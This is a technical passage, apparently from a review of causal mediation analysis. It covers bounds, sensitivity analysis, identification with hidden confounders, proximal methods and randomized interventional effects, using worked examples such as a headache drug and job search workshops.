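Assuming that nicotine has no direct effect on any individual solves this problem, but no trial can test that assumption. Chen and Lin also find that it leads to a stronger model than the one with independent errors. A researcher who wants to know whether hypertension is the mechanism needs this assumption, but a health authority deciding whether to promote nicotine-free cigarettes does not, because it only needs to know what removing nicotine would do, by whatever route.

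Chen and Lin point out that when the treatment affects a confounder, component effects measure something different from the natural indirect effect. Their example is prenatal care, which may prevent premature births partly by reducing pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. Care also reduces smoking, which affects both pre-eclampsia and premature birth. They divide care into help with smoking, prevention of pre-eclampsia and everything else, and reinterpret earlier estimates on that basis. Help with smoking lowers the odds of premature birth by 0.7 percent, and the other parts of care lower the odds by 54.3 percent. Prevention of pre-eclampsia raises the odds by 0.06 percent, which is not statistically significant. These figures could help a clinic decide what to offer, but none of them is the whole effect through pre-eclampsia, which would also include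 the part of smoking's effect that passes through pre-eclampsia.

### Treatments that are hard to split

Robins and colleagues see the main advantage of components as making claims about mechanisms testable in future trials, which statisticians can discuss with doctors in concrete terms. If the treatment can be divided, supporters of the independent-error model can take the results as reassurance that natural effects often correspond to real experiments, while sceptics can reply that the model is unnecessary where a suitable expanded graph exists.

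Some treatments are hard to split this way. Statins may prevent both dementia and death from heart disease by lowering cholesterol, so there is no obvious ingredient to remove. Stensrud and colleagues can separate the two effects only by imagining a surgical implant that carries cholesterol past the small vessels of the brain. They consider the effects well defined if such a division is possible in principle, but warn that far-fetched divisions make it hard to judge whether the conditions hold. Robins and Richardson imagine a world in which the body makes its own nicotine, and nicotine acts on identical receptors in the neck and the heart. Separating the two actions of smoking would then require chemically tagged nicotine and a "nano-cage" around the cells in the neck to catch it. A critic could conclude either that the natural direct effect has no meaning in this case or that the critic's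 own imagination is too limited.

Recent applications vary in how realistic their components are. *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* (2026) divides chemotherapy into a component that causes severe toxicity and one that prolongs survival, for example by killing cancer cells. But many chemotherapy drugs are toxic because they also kill healthy dividing cells, so this example is more like statins than DES. *Evaluating causal indirect effects when mediators are left-censored* (2026) divides an antibody treatment from ACTIV-2, a COVID-19 trial, into a component that lowers the amount of virus and one that affects hospitalization in other ways. It is hard to picture an antibody with only one of these components. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) takes the sensible view that separable effects answer a different question from natural effects and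 are useful only where the division is meaningful.

Sex and race seem to be the hardest cases because nobody can assign them. But an experimenter needs to be able to change only one component, so some questions about discrimination can still be answered. In the hiring example, an experimenter can change the sex stated on an application and leave the qualifications alone. If employers learn an applicant's sex only from the application, sending out men's applications under women's names measures the natural direct effect of sex on hiring. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) applies treatment decomposition to unfair tests. It is much harder to say what the components would be when asking how much of the effect of race on health passes through income. Race affects income and health through many of the same experiences, and no one has proposed an intervention that would change only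 its effect on income.

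## Bounds and sensitivity analysis for unidentified effects

An analyst who doubts cross-world independence and cannot split the treatment into parts can still report a range for the effect. Data that do not determine an effect may still confine it to an interval, which is called partial identification. An interval is valid if the effect must lie inside it, given the assumptions and the true probabilities that the data estimate. It is sharp if it is also as short as possible, meaning that for each end some model fits the data, satisfies the assumptions and gives the effect that value. A larger sample makes the estimates of the two ends more precise, but it does not shrink the interval to a point.

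### Dropping cross-world independence

In the trial of the headache drug, the total effect was 0.48 and the mediation formula gave a natural direct effect of 0.18. That figure relied on cross-world independence. Robins and Richardson derived bounds for binary variables that need only the single-world model. They start from

E[Y(1, M(0))] = P(Y(1, 0) = 1 and M(0) = 0) + P(Y(1, 1) = 1 and M(0) = 1)

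Each term is the share of patients who have two properties at once. The trial shows how common each property is, but not how often they occur together. If a share p of patients has one property and a share q has the other, the overlap is at least max(0, p + q − 1) and at most min(p, q). These limits are called Fréchet bounds.

| Patients who | Share with first property | Share with second property | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
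|---|---|---|---|---|
| would recover on the drug alone, and would not take aspirin if untreated | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| would recover on the drug with aspirin, and would take aspirin if untreated | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

So E[Y(1, M(0))] lies between 0 and 0.4. Subtracting E[Y(0)] = 0.14 puts the natural direct effect between −0.14 and 0.26. In general,

Σ_m max{0, P(m | A = 0) + P(Y = 1 | A = 1, m) − 1} − P(Y = 1 | A = 0) ≤ NDE ≤ Σ_m min{P(m | A = 0), P(Y = 1 | A = 1, m)} − P(Y = 1 | A = 0)

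The recovery rate on a headache-free drug is at its lower bound of zero if the fifth of patients who would take aspirin without the drug are the same fifth who would recover on the drug alone, and taking aspirin with the drug would prevent their recovery. The rate is at its upper bound of 40 percent if everyone who would take aspirin without the drug would recover with both medicines, and the fifth who would recover on the drug alone are all among the other patients.

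These bounds are sharp. Robins and Richardson show that the two terms can vary independently, so both can be at their smallest, or both at their largest, in the same population. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (Breum, Didelez and colleagues, 2025) describes the bounds more cautiously as valid but not necessarily sharp, because adding sharp bounds on separate terms can, in general, give a total that no model reaches.

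The interval for the direct effect includes zero, but the same bounds on E[Y(1, M(0))] imply a positive indirect effect through aspirin. Subtracting them from the treated recovery rate of 0.62 gives a total indirect effect between 0.22 and 0.62. At least 22 points of the drug's 48-point benefit therefore depend on the extra aspirin, whatever the cross-world dependence.

### Bounding how two values of a confounder pair up

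With a recanting witness and independent noise terms, we still don't know how L(0) and L(1) pair up, but the same overlap rule limits the possible pairings. In the two models that no experiment can tell apart, one third of people have L(0) = 0 and one third have L(1) = 1, so the share with both is between 0 and 1/3. The effect along A→L→M→Y is half this share, so it lies between 0 and 1/6. This interval is sharp because model II attains the lower bound and model I attains the upper bound.

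*On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (Miles, Kanki and colleagues, 2015) generalizes this calculation. If L is binary, the only unknown is the share of people with L(0) = L(1) = 1. The effect changes linearly with that share, so the smallest and largest possible shares give the bounds. If L has more levels, a linear program finds the bounds by searching all joint distributions of L(0) and L(1) with the correct marginal distributions.

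This is why the interval for the job search workshops was so narrow, at 3.2 to 4.4 points. The share of people who would be confident with or without the workshops could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, but in the result it is multiplied by two modest differences. A job protects people with low confidence by 10 points more than it protects the others, and among people who attend the workshops, high confidence raises employment by 30 points. The width is therefore 0.4 × 10 × 0.3 = 1.2 points.

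If the analyst also drops cross-world independence, the Fréchet bounds still apply, with P(Y = 1 | A = 1, m) replaced by its average over the values L takes under treatment. Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and Kelesitse Phiri showed this in 2014 for binary mediators, and Miles and colleagues extended it to mediators with more levels.

Miles and colleagues applied these methods to 6,627 HIV patients in Nigeria who had started one of two drug combinations. One combination seemed to fail more often to suppress the virus, and they wanted to know how much of the difference arose because patients adhered to one combination more closely than the other. Toxic side effects in the first six months are a treatment-affected confounder, as is early adherence. The side effects influence both later adherence and how well the drugs work.

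The estimated indirect effect depended on the assumptions. With cross-world independence and no adjustment for the early variables, it was very small, negative and statistically significant. Assuming that adherence and the early variables did not interact made it positive and significant, although a test suggested that this assumption was false. Assuming that treatment shifts each early variable in only one direction gave an imprecise, nonsignificant estimate. Without cross-world independence, the bounds were wide and included zero. Reporting only one of the first two results would have given a misleading impression of certainty.

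### Allowing hidden confounding as well

All of these bounds assume no ordinary hidden confounding of mediator and outcome. In 2008 Cai, Kuroki, Pearl and Tian derived bounds on controlled direct effects that allow for it, and in 2009 Sjölander, and separately Kaufman, Kaufman and MacLehose, did the same for natural direct effects. With a binary treatment, mediator and outcome, a person's mediator can respond to treatment in 4 ways and the outcome can respond to both in 16 ways, which makes 64 types of person. A randomized trial determines certain sums of the shares of people of each type. The direct effect is also a sum of these shares, so linear programming can find its smallest and largest possible values.

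For the headache drug, the direct effect is between −0.14 and 0.82. To get the upper end, note that 24 percent of treated patients went without aspirin and did not recover. At most 20 percent of all patients would take aspirin if untreated, so at least 4 percent would go without it either way and would not recover on a headache-free drug. At most 96 percent could therefore recover on such a drug, which gives 0.96 − 0.14 = 0.82. The total indirect effect could be anywhere from −0.34 to 0.62, so we can no longer conclude from the trial even that the extra aspirin helps. Assuming that the drug stops nobody from taking aspirin narrows the direct effect to between −0.02 and 0.62.

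Breum and colleagues prove that Sjölander's interval is never narrower than Robins and Richardson's. If every untreated patient has the same mediator value, the natural direct effect equals a controlled direct effect. Robins and Richardson's interval then shrinks to a point, but Sjölander's does not, because hidden confounding leaves the controlled effect unidentified too. Breum and colleagues also find that, with hidden confounding, the sharp bounds on separable direct effects are the same as those on natural direct effects. Assuming that the treatment can be split into components therefore does not narrow the bounds, although a trial of the components would.

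They illustrate the bounds with 530 infants at high risk of peanut allergy. By the age of five, 13.7 percent of those assigned to avoid peanuts were allergic, compared with 1.9 percent of those assigned to eat them. They ask how much of this 11.8-point difference does not come through a change in the ratio of two antibodies. L is the ratio at 30 months, and M is the ratio at 60 months. The direct effect is the effect along A→Y alone, with both ratios as they would be in children who eat peanuts.

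| Assumptions | Direct effect of avoiding peanuts |
|---|---|
| No hidden confounding, cross-world independence | 0.045 |
| No hidden confounding | 0 to 0.277 |
| Randomized treatment only | −0.051 to 0.949 |

Breum and colleagues take this as a sign that antibodies do not explain the whole effect. But both intervals include zero, so antibodies could explain all of it. The intervals also do not yet account for sampling error, and the second extends to more than twice the total effect.

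The bounds in the second row are not always sharp. Each term combines three properties, with a smallest overlap of max(0, p + q + r − 2), and summing the terms can give an interval that is wider than necessary. In some of Breum and colleagues' numerical examples, one end of this interval falls outside the interval that allows for hidden confounding, even though the latter requires weaker assumptions. Since both intervals are valid when there is no hidden confounding, an analyst can then use their intersection.

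### How strong confounding would have to be

Bounds include the most extreme possibilities, which may be implausible. A sensitivity analysis instead adds a parameter for how strongly an assumption is violated and shows how the result changes with it. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) proposed one for linear models. Its parameter is the correlation ρ between the noise terms of the mediator and the outcome, which is zero if there is no confounding. Since ρ cannot be estimated from the data, the analyst tries a range of values.

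This correlation determines δ, the amount that confounding adds to the estimated slope γ̂ of Y on M. If s_M is the standard deviation of M's noise and s that of the residuals from regressing Y on A and M, then

δ = ρs / (s_M √(1 − ρ²)),  corrected indirect effect = α(γ̂ − δ)

The corrected effect is zero when ρ equals the correlation between M and Y that remains after adjusting each for A. In the example of the educational programme that increases homework but has no effect on exam scores, suppose homework also has noise of its own. Regression then gives an indirect effect of 1/2, which the formula reduces to zero at ρ ≈ 0.71. This is the true correlation, because diligence accounts for half the variance of the homework noise and all the variation in scores. An analyst who did not know this would have to judge whether 0.71 was plausible. If a single hidden trait explained the same share of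 both noise terms, it would have to explain 71 percent of the variance of each to produce this correlation.

Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*, avoid the linear model. They describe the hidden traits, U, with two ratios. R_UY is the largest ratio by which U changes the risk of the outcome among treated people with the same mediator value. R_AU is the largest ratio by which some value of U is more common among treated than untreated people with the same mediator value. This second imbalance can arise even in a randomized trial, as it did when comparing students who did equal homework. The two ratios give a bounding factor

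B = R_AU × R_UY / (R_AU + R_UY − 1)

On the risk ratio scale, the true natural direct effect is at least the estimated ratio divided by B. U can include traits that cause only cross-world dependence, but the treatment must not affect U.

For the headache drug, the estimated direct risk ratio is 0.32/0.14 ≈ 2.29. The direct effect could be zero only if B is at least 2.29, which requires both ratios to exceed 2.29 and at least one to be 4 or more.

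Ding and VanderWeele's example is a study of genetic variants on chromosome 15 that are associated with both smoking and lung cancer. It compared people with two copies of the risk variant to people with none. The estimated direct effect, not through cigarettes smoked per day, was a risk ratio of 1.72 (95 percent confidence interval 1.34 to 2.21). The indirect effect was 1.03 (0.99 to 1.07).

| To reduce to 1 | Both ratios must exceed | The larger must exceed |
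|---|---|---|
| The estimate, 1.72 | 1.72 | 2.83 |
| The lower confidence limit, 1.34 | 1.34 | 2.02 |

These are fairly strong requirements, and the weak link between the variants and smoking makes them harder to meet. The imbalance R_AU arises only because the analysis compares people who smoke the same amount, so it is usually smaller than the variants' own association with smoking. If it is at most 1.40, U would have to multiply the risk of lung cancer by 8.93 to bring the lower confidence limit down to 1. No value is high enough to bring the estimate itself down to 1, because under the article's formula B is never larger than R_AU. The article nevertheless gives 11.47 as the threshold for the estimate.

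So confounding is unlikely to explain the direct effect. Smoking could still be involved, because the mediator was only the number of cigarettes. For example, the variants could have led people to inhale more from each cigarette.

*MediPFN* (2026), a machine-learning method for mediation analysis, uses similar parameters for a binary hidden trait, following an earlier approach of VanderWeele's. The first parameter is how much the trait changes the average outcome among treated people with the same mediator value. The second is the trait's prevalence among treated people minus its prevalence among untreated people with the same mediator value. If both are constant, the true total indirect effect is the estimate plus their product. The estimate for the headache drug is 0.30, so the true effect would be zero if, for example, the trait raised the recovery rate by 60 percentage points and was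 50 percentage points less common among treated patients than among untreated patients with the same aspirin use.

*Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* extends sensitivity analysis to path-specific effects with several mediators. The analyst specifies functions that describe how far cross-world independence fails, then estimates the effect under each choice. The method is developed for discrete intermediate variables, and choosing plausible functions becomes harder as their number grows. *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation* (2026) combines sharp sensitivity bounds with calibration, which usually means using measured covariates to judge how strong an unmeasured one might be.

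### When an interval can guide a decision

Whether an interval is too wide depends on the question. Without hidden confounding, the headache drug's manufacturer can be sure that removing the headache would reduce the drug's benefit by at least 22 points if aspirin use fell to its untreated level. But the manufacturer can't tell from the same data whether the headache-free drug would be better than no drug, because its effect could be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.26. If there is hidden confounding, the data can't answer either question.

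If there is no hidden confounding, the interval is narrow when nearly all untreated people have the same mediator value. For a binary mediator, its width is at most twice the share of untreated people with the less common value. The width is 0.4 for the headache drug, but it would be at most 0.04 if only 2 percent of untreated patients took aspirin.

Covariates that predict the mediator help for the same reason. Suppose a fifth of patients have chronic back pain. Without the drug, 90 percent of them would take aspirin, as would 2.5 percent of other patients. Overall use is still 20 percent, but if the analyst calculates the bounds within each group and averages them, the width is at most 2 × (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.025) = 0.08. Miles and colleagues show that this averaging is valid for the Fréchet bounds if the covariates precede treatment.

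Assumptions about the direction of an effect can also narrow the bounds. If aspirin never prevents a treated patient's recovery, at least the 20 percent who would recover on the drug alone would also recover on the headache-free drug. The lower bound then rises from −0.14 to 0.06, so the interval excludes zero. No trial could confirm this assumption for every patient, but a doctor can judge it more easily than cross-world independence. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, note that background knowledge rarely helps to justify cross-world independence, and give an applied example in which that independence fails even without a treatment-affected confounder.

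## Complete identification with hidden confounders, from 2013

Only some hidden confounders prevent researchers from identifying a path-specific effect. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (Shpitser, 2012; published in a journal in 2013) gives a test for which ones do. The test extends the recanting witness criterion to graphs with unmeasured common causes.

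### Districts

A two-headed arrow, as in M ↔ Y, means that some unmeasured variable affects both M and Y. A district is a set of variables connected by two-headed arrows, directly or in a chain. If L ↔ M and M ↔ Y, then L, M and Y form one district, even if no hidden variable affects both L and Y. A variable with no two-headed arrows is a district by itself.

Shpitser tests an effect by removing the treatment from the graph, keeping only the outcome and the variables that still lead to it, and finding the districts. A district is recanting if an open path and a blocked path from the treatment both enter it directly. A recanting witness is the special case where both paths enter at the same variable. Shpitser proves that the results of all possible experiments determine the effect if and only if no district is recanting, provided the noise terms are independent apart from the hidden causes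 in the graph.

For example, suppose that an unrecorded trait U affects both aspirin use and recovery in the trial of the headache drug. The natural direct effect needs A→Y to carry the value 1 and A→M to carry the value 0. M and Y are in the same district, so the district is recanting, although neither variable is a witness. The construction in Shpitser's proof gives two models of this graph, in which U is a fair coin:

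- Model I: M = 1 if exactly one of A and U is 1. Y = 1 if an odd number of A, M and U are 1.
- Model II: M = U. Y = 1 if exactly one of M and U is 1.

| | Model I | Model II |
|---|---|---|
| Share taking aspirin, with or without the drug | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Recovery rate in a trial of the drug, either arm | 0 | 0 |
| Recovery rate in a trial that sets drug and aspirin, any combination | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Recovery rate on the drug with untreated aspirin use, Y(1, M(0)) | 1 | 0 |

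In model I, the drug's direct benefit and the change in aspirin use cancel out in every patient, so a drug that caused no headache would cure everyone, while in model II it would cure nobody. Both models predict the same results for trials that set the drug, the aspirin or both. Some combinations of values never occur in these models, but Shpitser shows that the models still disagree after adding a little noise to make every combination possible.

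### An effect that survives hidden confounding

Shpitser's main example concerns HIV drugs whose side effects can lead patients to skip doses. Shpitser follows treatment over two months, but one treatment is enough to show the method. Let A be the drug combination (1 for new, 0 for old), L severe side effects, M adherence and Y survival. The graph is the six-arrow graph from the job search example with L ↔ Y added, because overall health, which is hard to measure, affects both side effects and survival.

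Consider the effect along A→M→Y, which is the effect of the new drugs through adherence for reasons other than side effects, such as fewer pills. The arrow A→M carries 1, and A→L and A→Y carry 0. The districts are {M} and {L, Y}, and each receives only one value, so the effect is identifiable:

P(Y(0, L(0), M(1, L(0))) = y)

(1) = Σ_l Σ_m P(L(0) = l, Y(0, l, m) = y, M(1, l) = m)

(2) = Σ_l Σ_m P(L(0) = l, Y(0, l, m) = y) P(M(1, l) = m)

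(3) = Σ_l Σ_m P(l | A = 0) P(y | A = 0, l, m) P(m | A = 1, l)

Step 1 lists the possible values of L and M. Step 2 separates the districts, which is valid because they share no hidden cause and the noise terms are independent. L and Y stay in one factor because overall health links them. Step 3 replaces each factor with observed frequencies, which is valid if nothing hidden affects the choice of treatment.

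Suppose that 30 percent of patients on the old drugs have severe side effects, and that the other frequencies are as follows.

| | No severe side effects | Severe side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence on the old drugs | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Adherence on the new drugs | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Survival on the old drugs, adherent | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Survival on the old drugs, not adherent | 0.4 | 0.3 |

With the new drugs' adherence, survival would be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76 without severe side effects and 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48 with them. The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.76 + 0.3 × 0.48 = 0.676. The same calculation with the old drugs' adherence gives 0.611, so the effect along A→M→Y is an increase of 6.5 percentage points. The data do not show how much side effects themselves reduce survival, because patients with severe side effects may have been less healthy to begin with. But the formula uses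 only how often side effects and survival occur together on the old drugs.

Other effects in this graph need L and Y to receive different values, and the same hidden cause makes these effects unidentifiable. The next table shows which effects can still be identified when there is a single hidden common cause.

| Open paths | L ↔ Y | L ↔ M | M ↔ Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→Y | No | Yes | No |
| A→M→Y | Yes | No | No |
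| A→L→Y and A→L→M→Y | No | No | Yes |

All three effects are identifiable when there are no hidden causes. If a trait is unmeasured, whether an effect is still identifiable depends on which path researchers are studying.

### The complete algorithm

Computer scientists had solved the corresponding problem for total effects by 2006. Given a graph with two-headed arrows, their ID algorithm either returns a formula for the effect or fails, in which case observational data cannot determine the effect. The formula has one factor per district. Shpitser shows that, if no district is recanting, observational data determine a path-specific effect exactly when they determine the distribution of Y(a). The formula for the path-specific effect is the one for Y(1), with A changed to 0 in the factors for districts that the treatment enters through blocked arrows.

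Robins and colleagues reach the same result by splitting the treatment into components. They describe the method as the ID algorithm plus one extra step, which in effect checks that each district receives only one treatment value. The two parts detect different problems. If a hidden trait affects both who takes the headache drug and who takes aspirin, observational data cannot determine the drug's effect on aspirin use, but a randomized trial can. If a hidden trait affects both aspirin use and recovery, a trial doesn't help, because the district {M, Y} is still recanting.

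The method is complete, meaning it finds a formula whenever one exists. If it fails, there are two models with the same graph and data but different effects, like the two models of the headache drug. The data may still confine the effect to an interval.

Completeness is relative to the assumptions that the graph expresses. In the ivermectin example, the hidden inclination to accept treatment puts a two-headed arrow between M and Y, so the ID algorithm classifies the controlled direct effect of access to the clinic as not identifiable. Yet Robins and colleagues show that the data do identify it, because the inclination never affects both variables in the same study, which a two-headed arrow cannot express. Shpitser also warns that none of his identification results hold without the independent-error model or at least some of the cross-world independences it implies.

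### Effects within a subgroup

An effect can be identifiable for the whole population but not for a subgroup, as Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson (2019) show in *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects*. Suppose that patients who visited a clinic often last year (C) are more likely to get the headache drug. Some visited because of chronic pain, which also leads them to take aspirin. Others visited because their disease was severe, which makes recovery less likely. Nobody recorded pain or severity, and the two are unrelated in the population.

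Here C ↔ M and C ↔ Y, but C affects recovery only through the drug. For the population as a whole, C drops out of the test because it no longer leads to recovery once the treatment is removed. That leaves the separate districts {M} and {Y}, and the formula is

P(Y(1, M(0)) = y) = Σ_m P(Y(1) = y | M(1) = m) P(M(0) = m)

The analyst obtains each distribution on the right by averaging over C, for example P(M(0) = m) = Σ_c P(m | A = 0, c) P(c). But to study an effect among frequent visitors, the analyst must return C to the graph, where it connects M and Y in a single recanting district. C connects them because a frequent visitor without chronic pain is more likely to have severe disease, so pain and severity are associated within the subgroup and confound the relationship between aspirin use and recovery.

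Malinsky and colleagues give a complete algorithm for such conditional effects. It relies on the potential outcomes calculus, their restatement of Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for relating experimental and observed distributions. The do-calculus cannot express nested counterfactuals. The new version can, because it works in a graph that gives each arrow out of the treatment its own copy of A. In simplified form, the three rules let the analyst

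- drop a variable from the condition if it is independent of the outcome given the other conditions, under the intervention in question;
- exchange observing Z = z for setting Z to z if Z's natural value is independent of the outcome given the other conditions, once Z is set;
- drop an intervention that has no remaining directed path to the outcome.

The algorithm uses the second rule to turn as many conditions as possible into interventions. It then identifies the joint distribution of the outcome and any remaining conditions and divides by the distribution of those conditions. For frequent clinic visitors, C must remain a condition, and the algorithm fails because the joint distribution of C and the outcome is not identifiable.

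### Combining records with partial experiments

Researchers often have some experiments but not all of them. Correa, Lee and Bareinboim (2021), in *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*, give a complete algorithm for any collection of observational and experimental distributions. It starts from their counterfactual unnesting theorem, which for the natural direct effect gives

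P(Y(1, M(0)) = y) = Σ_m P(Y(1, m) = y, M(0) = m)

This is the first step in the derivation of the mediation formula, and the theorem extends it to any nested counterfactual. It replaces each inner counterfactual with a fixed value, adds the event that the inner counterfactual takes that value, and sums over all possible values. The resulting probability can then be split into factors by district, and different factors may come from different data sets.

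Suppose that patients prone to pain avoid the headache drug, that nobody recorded this, and that nothing hidden affects recovery. In hospital records, treated patients recover 20 percent of the time without aspirin and 80 percent of the time with it. Among untreated patients, 40 percent take aspirin, but this figure is misleading because so many of them are prone to pain. In an experiment that withholds the drug from a random sample, only 20 percent take aspirin and 14 percent recover. Combining the records with the experiment gives the same natural direct effect as the earlier trial, 0.32 − 0.14 = 0.18, without assigning anyone to take the drug. If untreated patients recover 10 percent of the time without aspirin and 30 percent of the time with it, the records alone would give 0.44 − 0.18 = 0.26.

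### Proxies for what nobody measured

Two 2026 articles use proxies, which are measured variables that carry information about an unmeasured one. In *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, the unmeasured variable is the treatment-affected confounder L.

Suppose participants in the job search trial answered two yes-or-no questions, W and Z, related to their confidence, but nobody measured confidence itself. We want to know how many people would find work if the workshops helped them in every way except by changing their confidence.

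| Group | Answered yes to W | Found work |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops, yes to Z | 75% | 67% |
| Workshops, no to Z | 45% | 49% |
| Booklet | 50% | not needed |

Scoring each "yes" to W as 0.82 and each "no" as 0.22 reproduces both employment rates, since 0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.22 = 0.67 and 0.45 × 0.82 + 0.55 × 0.22 = 0.49. The average score in the booklet group is 0.52, so 52 percent would find work. The earlier figures give the same answer. In those figures, 40 percent of the booklet group had high confidence, and the workshops led to employment rates of 40 percent at low confidence and 70 percent at high confidence.

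The scores form what the article calls a bridge function. The effect on depression requires two of them, h₀ and h₁. Leaving out covariates, they satisfy

E[Y | Z, M, A = 0] = E[h₀(W, M) | Z, M, A = 0]

E[h₀(W, M) | Z, A = 1] = E[h₁(W) | Z, A = 1]

and the average of h₁(W) in the booklet group equals E[Y(0, L(0), M(1, L(0)))]. This works under two proxy conditions. Among people with the same confidence, W must be independent of treatment, employment and Z. Among people with the same confidence and treatment, Z must be independent of employment and depression.

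The method also requires the proxies to be complete, meaning that any variation in the hidden variable L shows up in the proxy. This is unrelated to the completeness of an algorithm. Formally, if a function of L averages zero at every value of Z, the function must itself be zero. If Z were unrelated to confidence, the first two rows of the table would be the same and could not determine the scores. For categorical variables, the proxies need at least as many categories as L.

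*Proximal Path-Specific Inference* covers a different case, in which researchers have measured L but a hidden U affects the treatment, L, M and Y. One proxy, Z, may influence treatment but must otherwise be unrelated to L, M, Y and W among people with the same U. The other, W, may influence the outcome but must be unrelated to treatment, L and M among people with the same U. The completeness conditions now concern U, and the article still assumes cross-world independence among people with the same U and covariates.

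These results are consistent with the impossibility theorems. Both articles study only the effect along A→M→Y, for which L is not a recanting witness. The natural indirect effect through M remains unidentifiable. In the second article, U does create a recanting district, but Shpitser's theorem allows hidden variables of any complexity, while the completeness condition rules out variation in U that the proxies miss. In the headache drug example, treated patients with U = 1 never take aspirin in model I and always take it in model II, so even a noisy proxy for U would distinguish the two models.

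*Proximal Path-Specific Inference* applies its method to 174,042 US births to Asian mothers outside California from 2016 to 2024. It estimates that adequate prenatal care, acting through pre-eclampsia but not smoking, lowers the risk of premature birth by 0.06 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.07). Earlier analyses had suggested that care raises the risk through pre-eclampsia. Its four other estimators give reductions of 0.03 to 0.05 percentage points, and the confidence interval for one of them includes zero.

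But the proxies are hard to defend. Z is marital status and W is high blood pressure before pregnancy, which the article assumes has no direct effect on prenatal care or pre-eclampsia. High blood pressure is a well-known risk factor for pre-eclampsia, though, and doctors usually monitor these patients more closely. Both proxies also have only two categories, so they can capture a hidden trait with at most two levels under the article's rule for categorical variables, but its list of hidden confounders includes income, unstable housing, chronic stress, violence and racism.

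## Randomized interventional effects as a substitute, from 2014

When the treatment affects a confounder of the mediator and outcome, researchers can't identify the natural indirect effect, even with a better algorithm or another experiment on the same variables. Since 2014, many applied researchers have estimated a substitute called a randomized interventional effect. For the natural effect, each person's mediator is set to the value that person would have had under the other treatment. The substitute instead uses a random draw from the values that people in general would have had under that treatment. In the job search trial, researchers then need to know only how many people would find work with the workshops, not which ones.

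The idea is older than 2014. Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2012) defined direct effects this way, without counterfactuals, in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, first presented in 2006. They compare two treatments while keeping the mediator's distribution the same under both, as when statisticians compare death rates in two towns by applying each town's rates to a single age distribution. They call the result the natural direct effect when the mediator has its baseline distribution. But they require that drawing the mediator at random from its distribution under a treatment gives the same outcomes as the treatment alone, and a confounder affected by treatment generally violates this requirement. Tyler VanderWeele, Stijn Vansteelandt and James Robins dropped the requirement in 2014 and presented the effects as quantities in their own right.

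### Definition and formula

Let G(a') be a random draw from the distribution of M(a') among people with the same baseline covariates. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, gives the 2014 definitions as

Interventional direct effect = E[Y(1, G(0))] − E[Y(0, G(0))]

Interventional indirect effect = E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))]

This indirect effect keeps everyone on the treatment. A version that keeps everyone at baseline is E[Y(0, G(1))] − E[Y(0, G(0))]. Leaving out the covariates, the formula for each average takes two steps:

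E[Y(a, G(a'))]

(1) = Σ_m E[Y(a, m)] P(M(a') = m)

(2) = Σ_m Σ_l E[Y | A = a, l, m] P(l | A = a) P(m | A = a')

Step 1 holds because a lottery assigns each person's mediator value, so the value is unrelated to how that person would respond to it. The mediation formula needed cross-world independence at this point. Step 2 applies the g-formula separately to a trial that sets treatment and mediator and to a trial that sets only treatment. Both applications are valid under the single-world model, and L(0) and L(1) never appear together. An experimenter could check the result by assigning the treatment and then assigning the mediator by lottery, with the frequencies seen in the other arm.

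In the earlier illustration of the job search trial, the workshops raise employment from 38 to 58 percent, and a job lowers the risk of depression by an average of 16 percentage points when people get the booklet. The interventional indirect effect when everyone gets the booklet is therefore a reduction of 0.20 × 16 = 3.2 percentage points, which is the lower end of the 3.2-to-4.4-point range for the natural indirect effect.

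If the treatment affects no confounder, the formula reduces to the mediation formula, but the result means something different. In the trial of the headache drug, the mediation formula gave a recovery rate of 32 percent for E[Y(1, M(0))]. Even if cross-world independence fails, this is the right prediction for a programme that gives everyone the drug and a random fifth of them aspirin as well. But it can be wrong for a headache-free drug, as in the earlier example where the true rate was 20 percent.

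### How a lottery can reverse the sign

Since data determine the interventional effect, it must be the same in any two models that fit the same data. Consider the pair of models that Avin and colleagues built, in which M always equals L and the effect along A→L→M→Y is 1/6 in model I and 0 in model II. With everyone at baseline, the interventional indirect effect through M is

E[Y(0, G(1))] − E[Y(0, G(0))] = 16/18 − 17/18 = −1/18

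in both. It is wrong for both models, and for model I it even has the wrong sign.

Without a lottery, the average outcome at baseline is 15/18. One third of people have L = 0. They also have M = 0, so their outcome depends on the coin. A lottery with the baseline frequencies gives M = 1 to two thirds of this group, which guarantees them Y = 1 and raises the average to 17/18, even without the treatment. The treatment reduces the frequency of M = 1 from two thirds to one third, and a lottery with these new frequencies lowers the average from 17/18 to 16/18.

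In model I, the treatment takes M = 1 away from people who already have L = 1 and so do not need it, and gives it to everyone who does need it. The lottery reduces M by the same amount overall but without this targeting, which produced the entire benefit.

### An indirect effect when nobody is affected

Miles proposed the test that Chen and Lin later applied to separable effects, that an indirect effect should be zero if the treatment affects nobody through the mediator. Interventional effects can fail it, and Miles's counterexample is easy to restate as a job search trial with two equal groups:

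| | Share with a job, booklet | Share with a job, workshops | Who avoids depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 75% | 75%, the same people | Those with a job |
| Second half | 25% | 75% | Everyone with the workshops, no one with the booklet |

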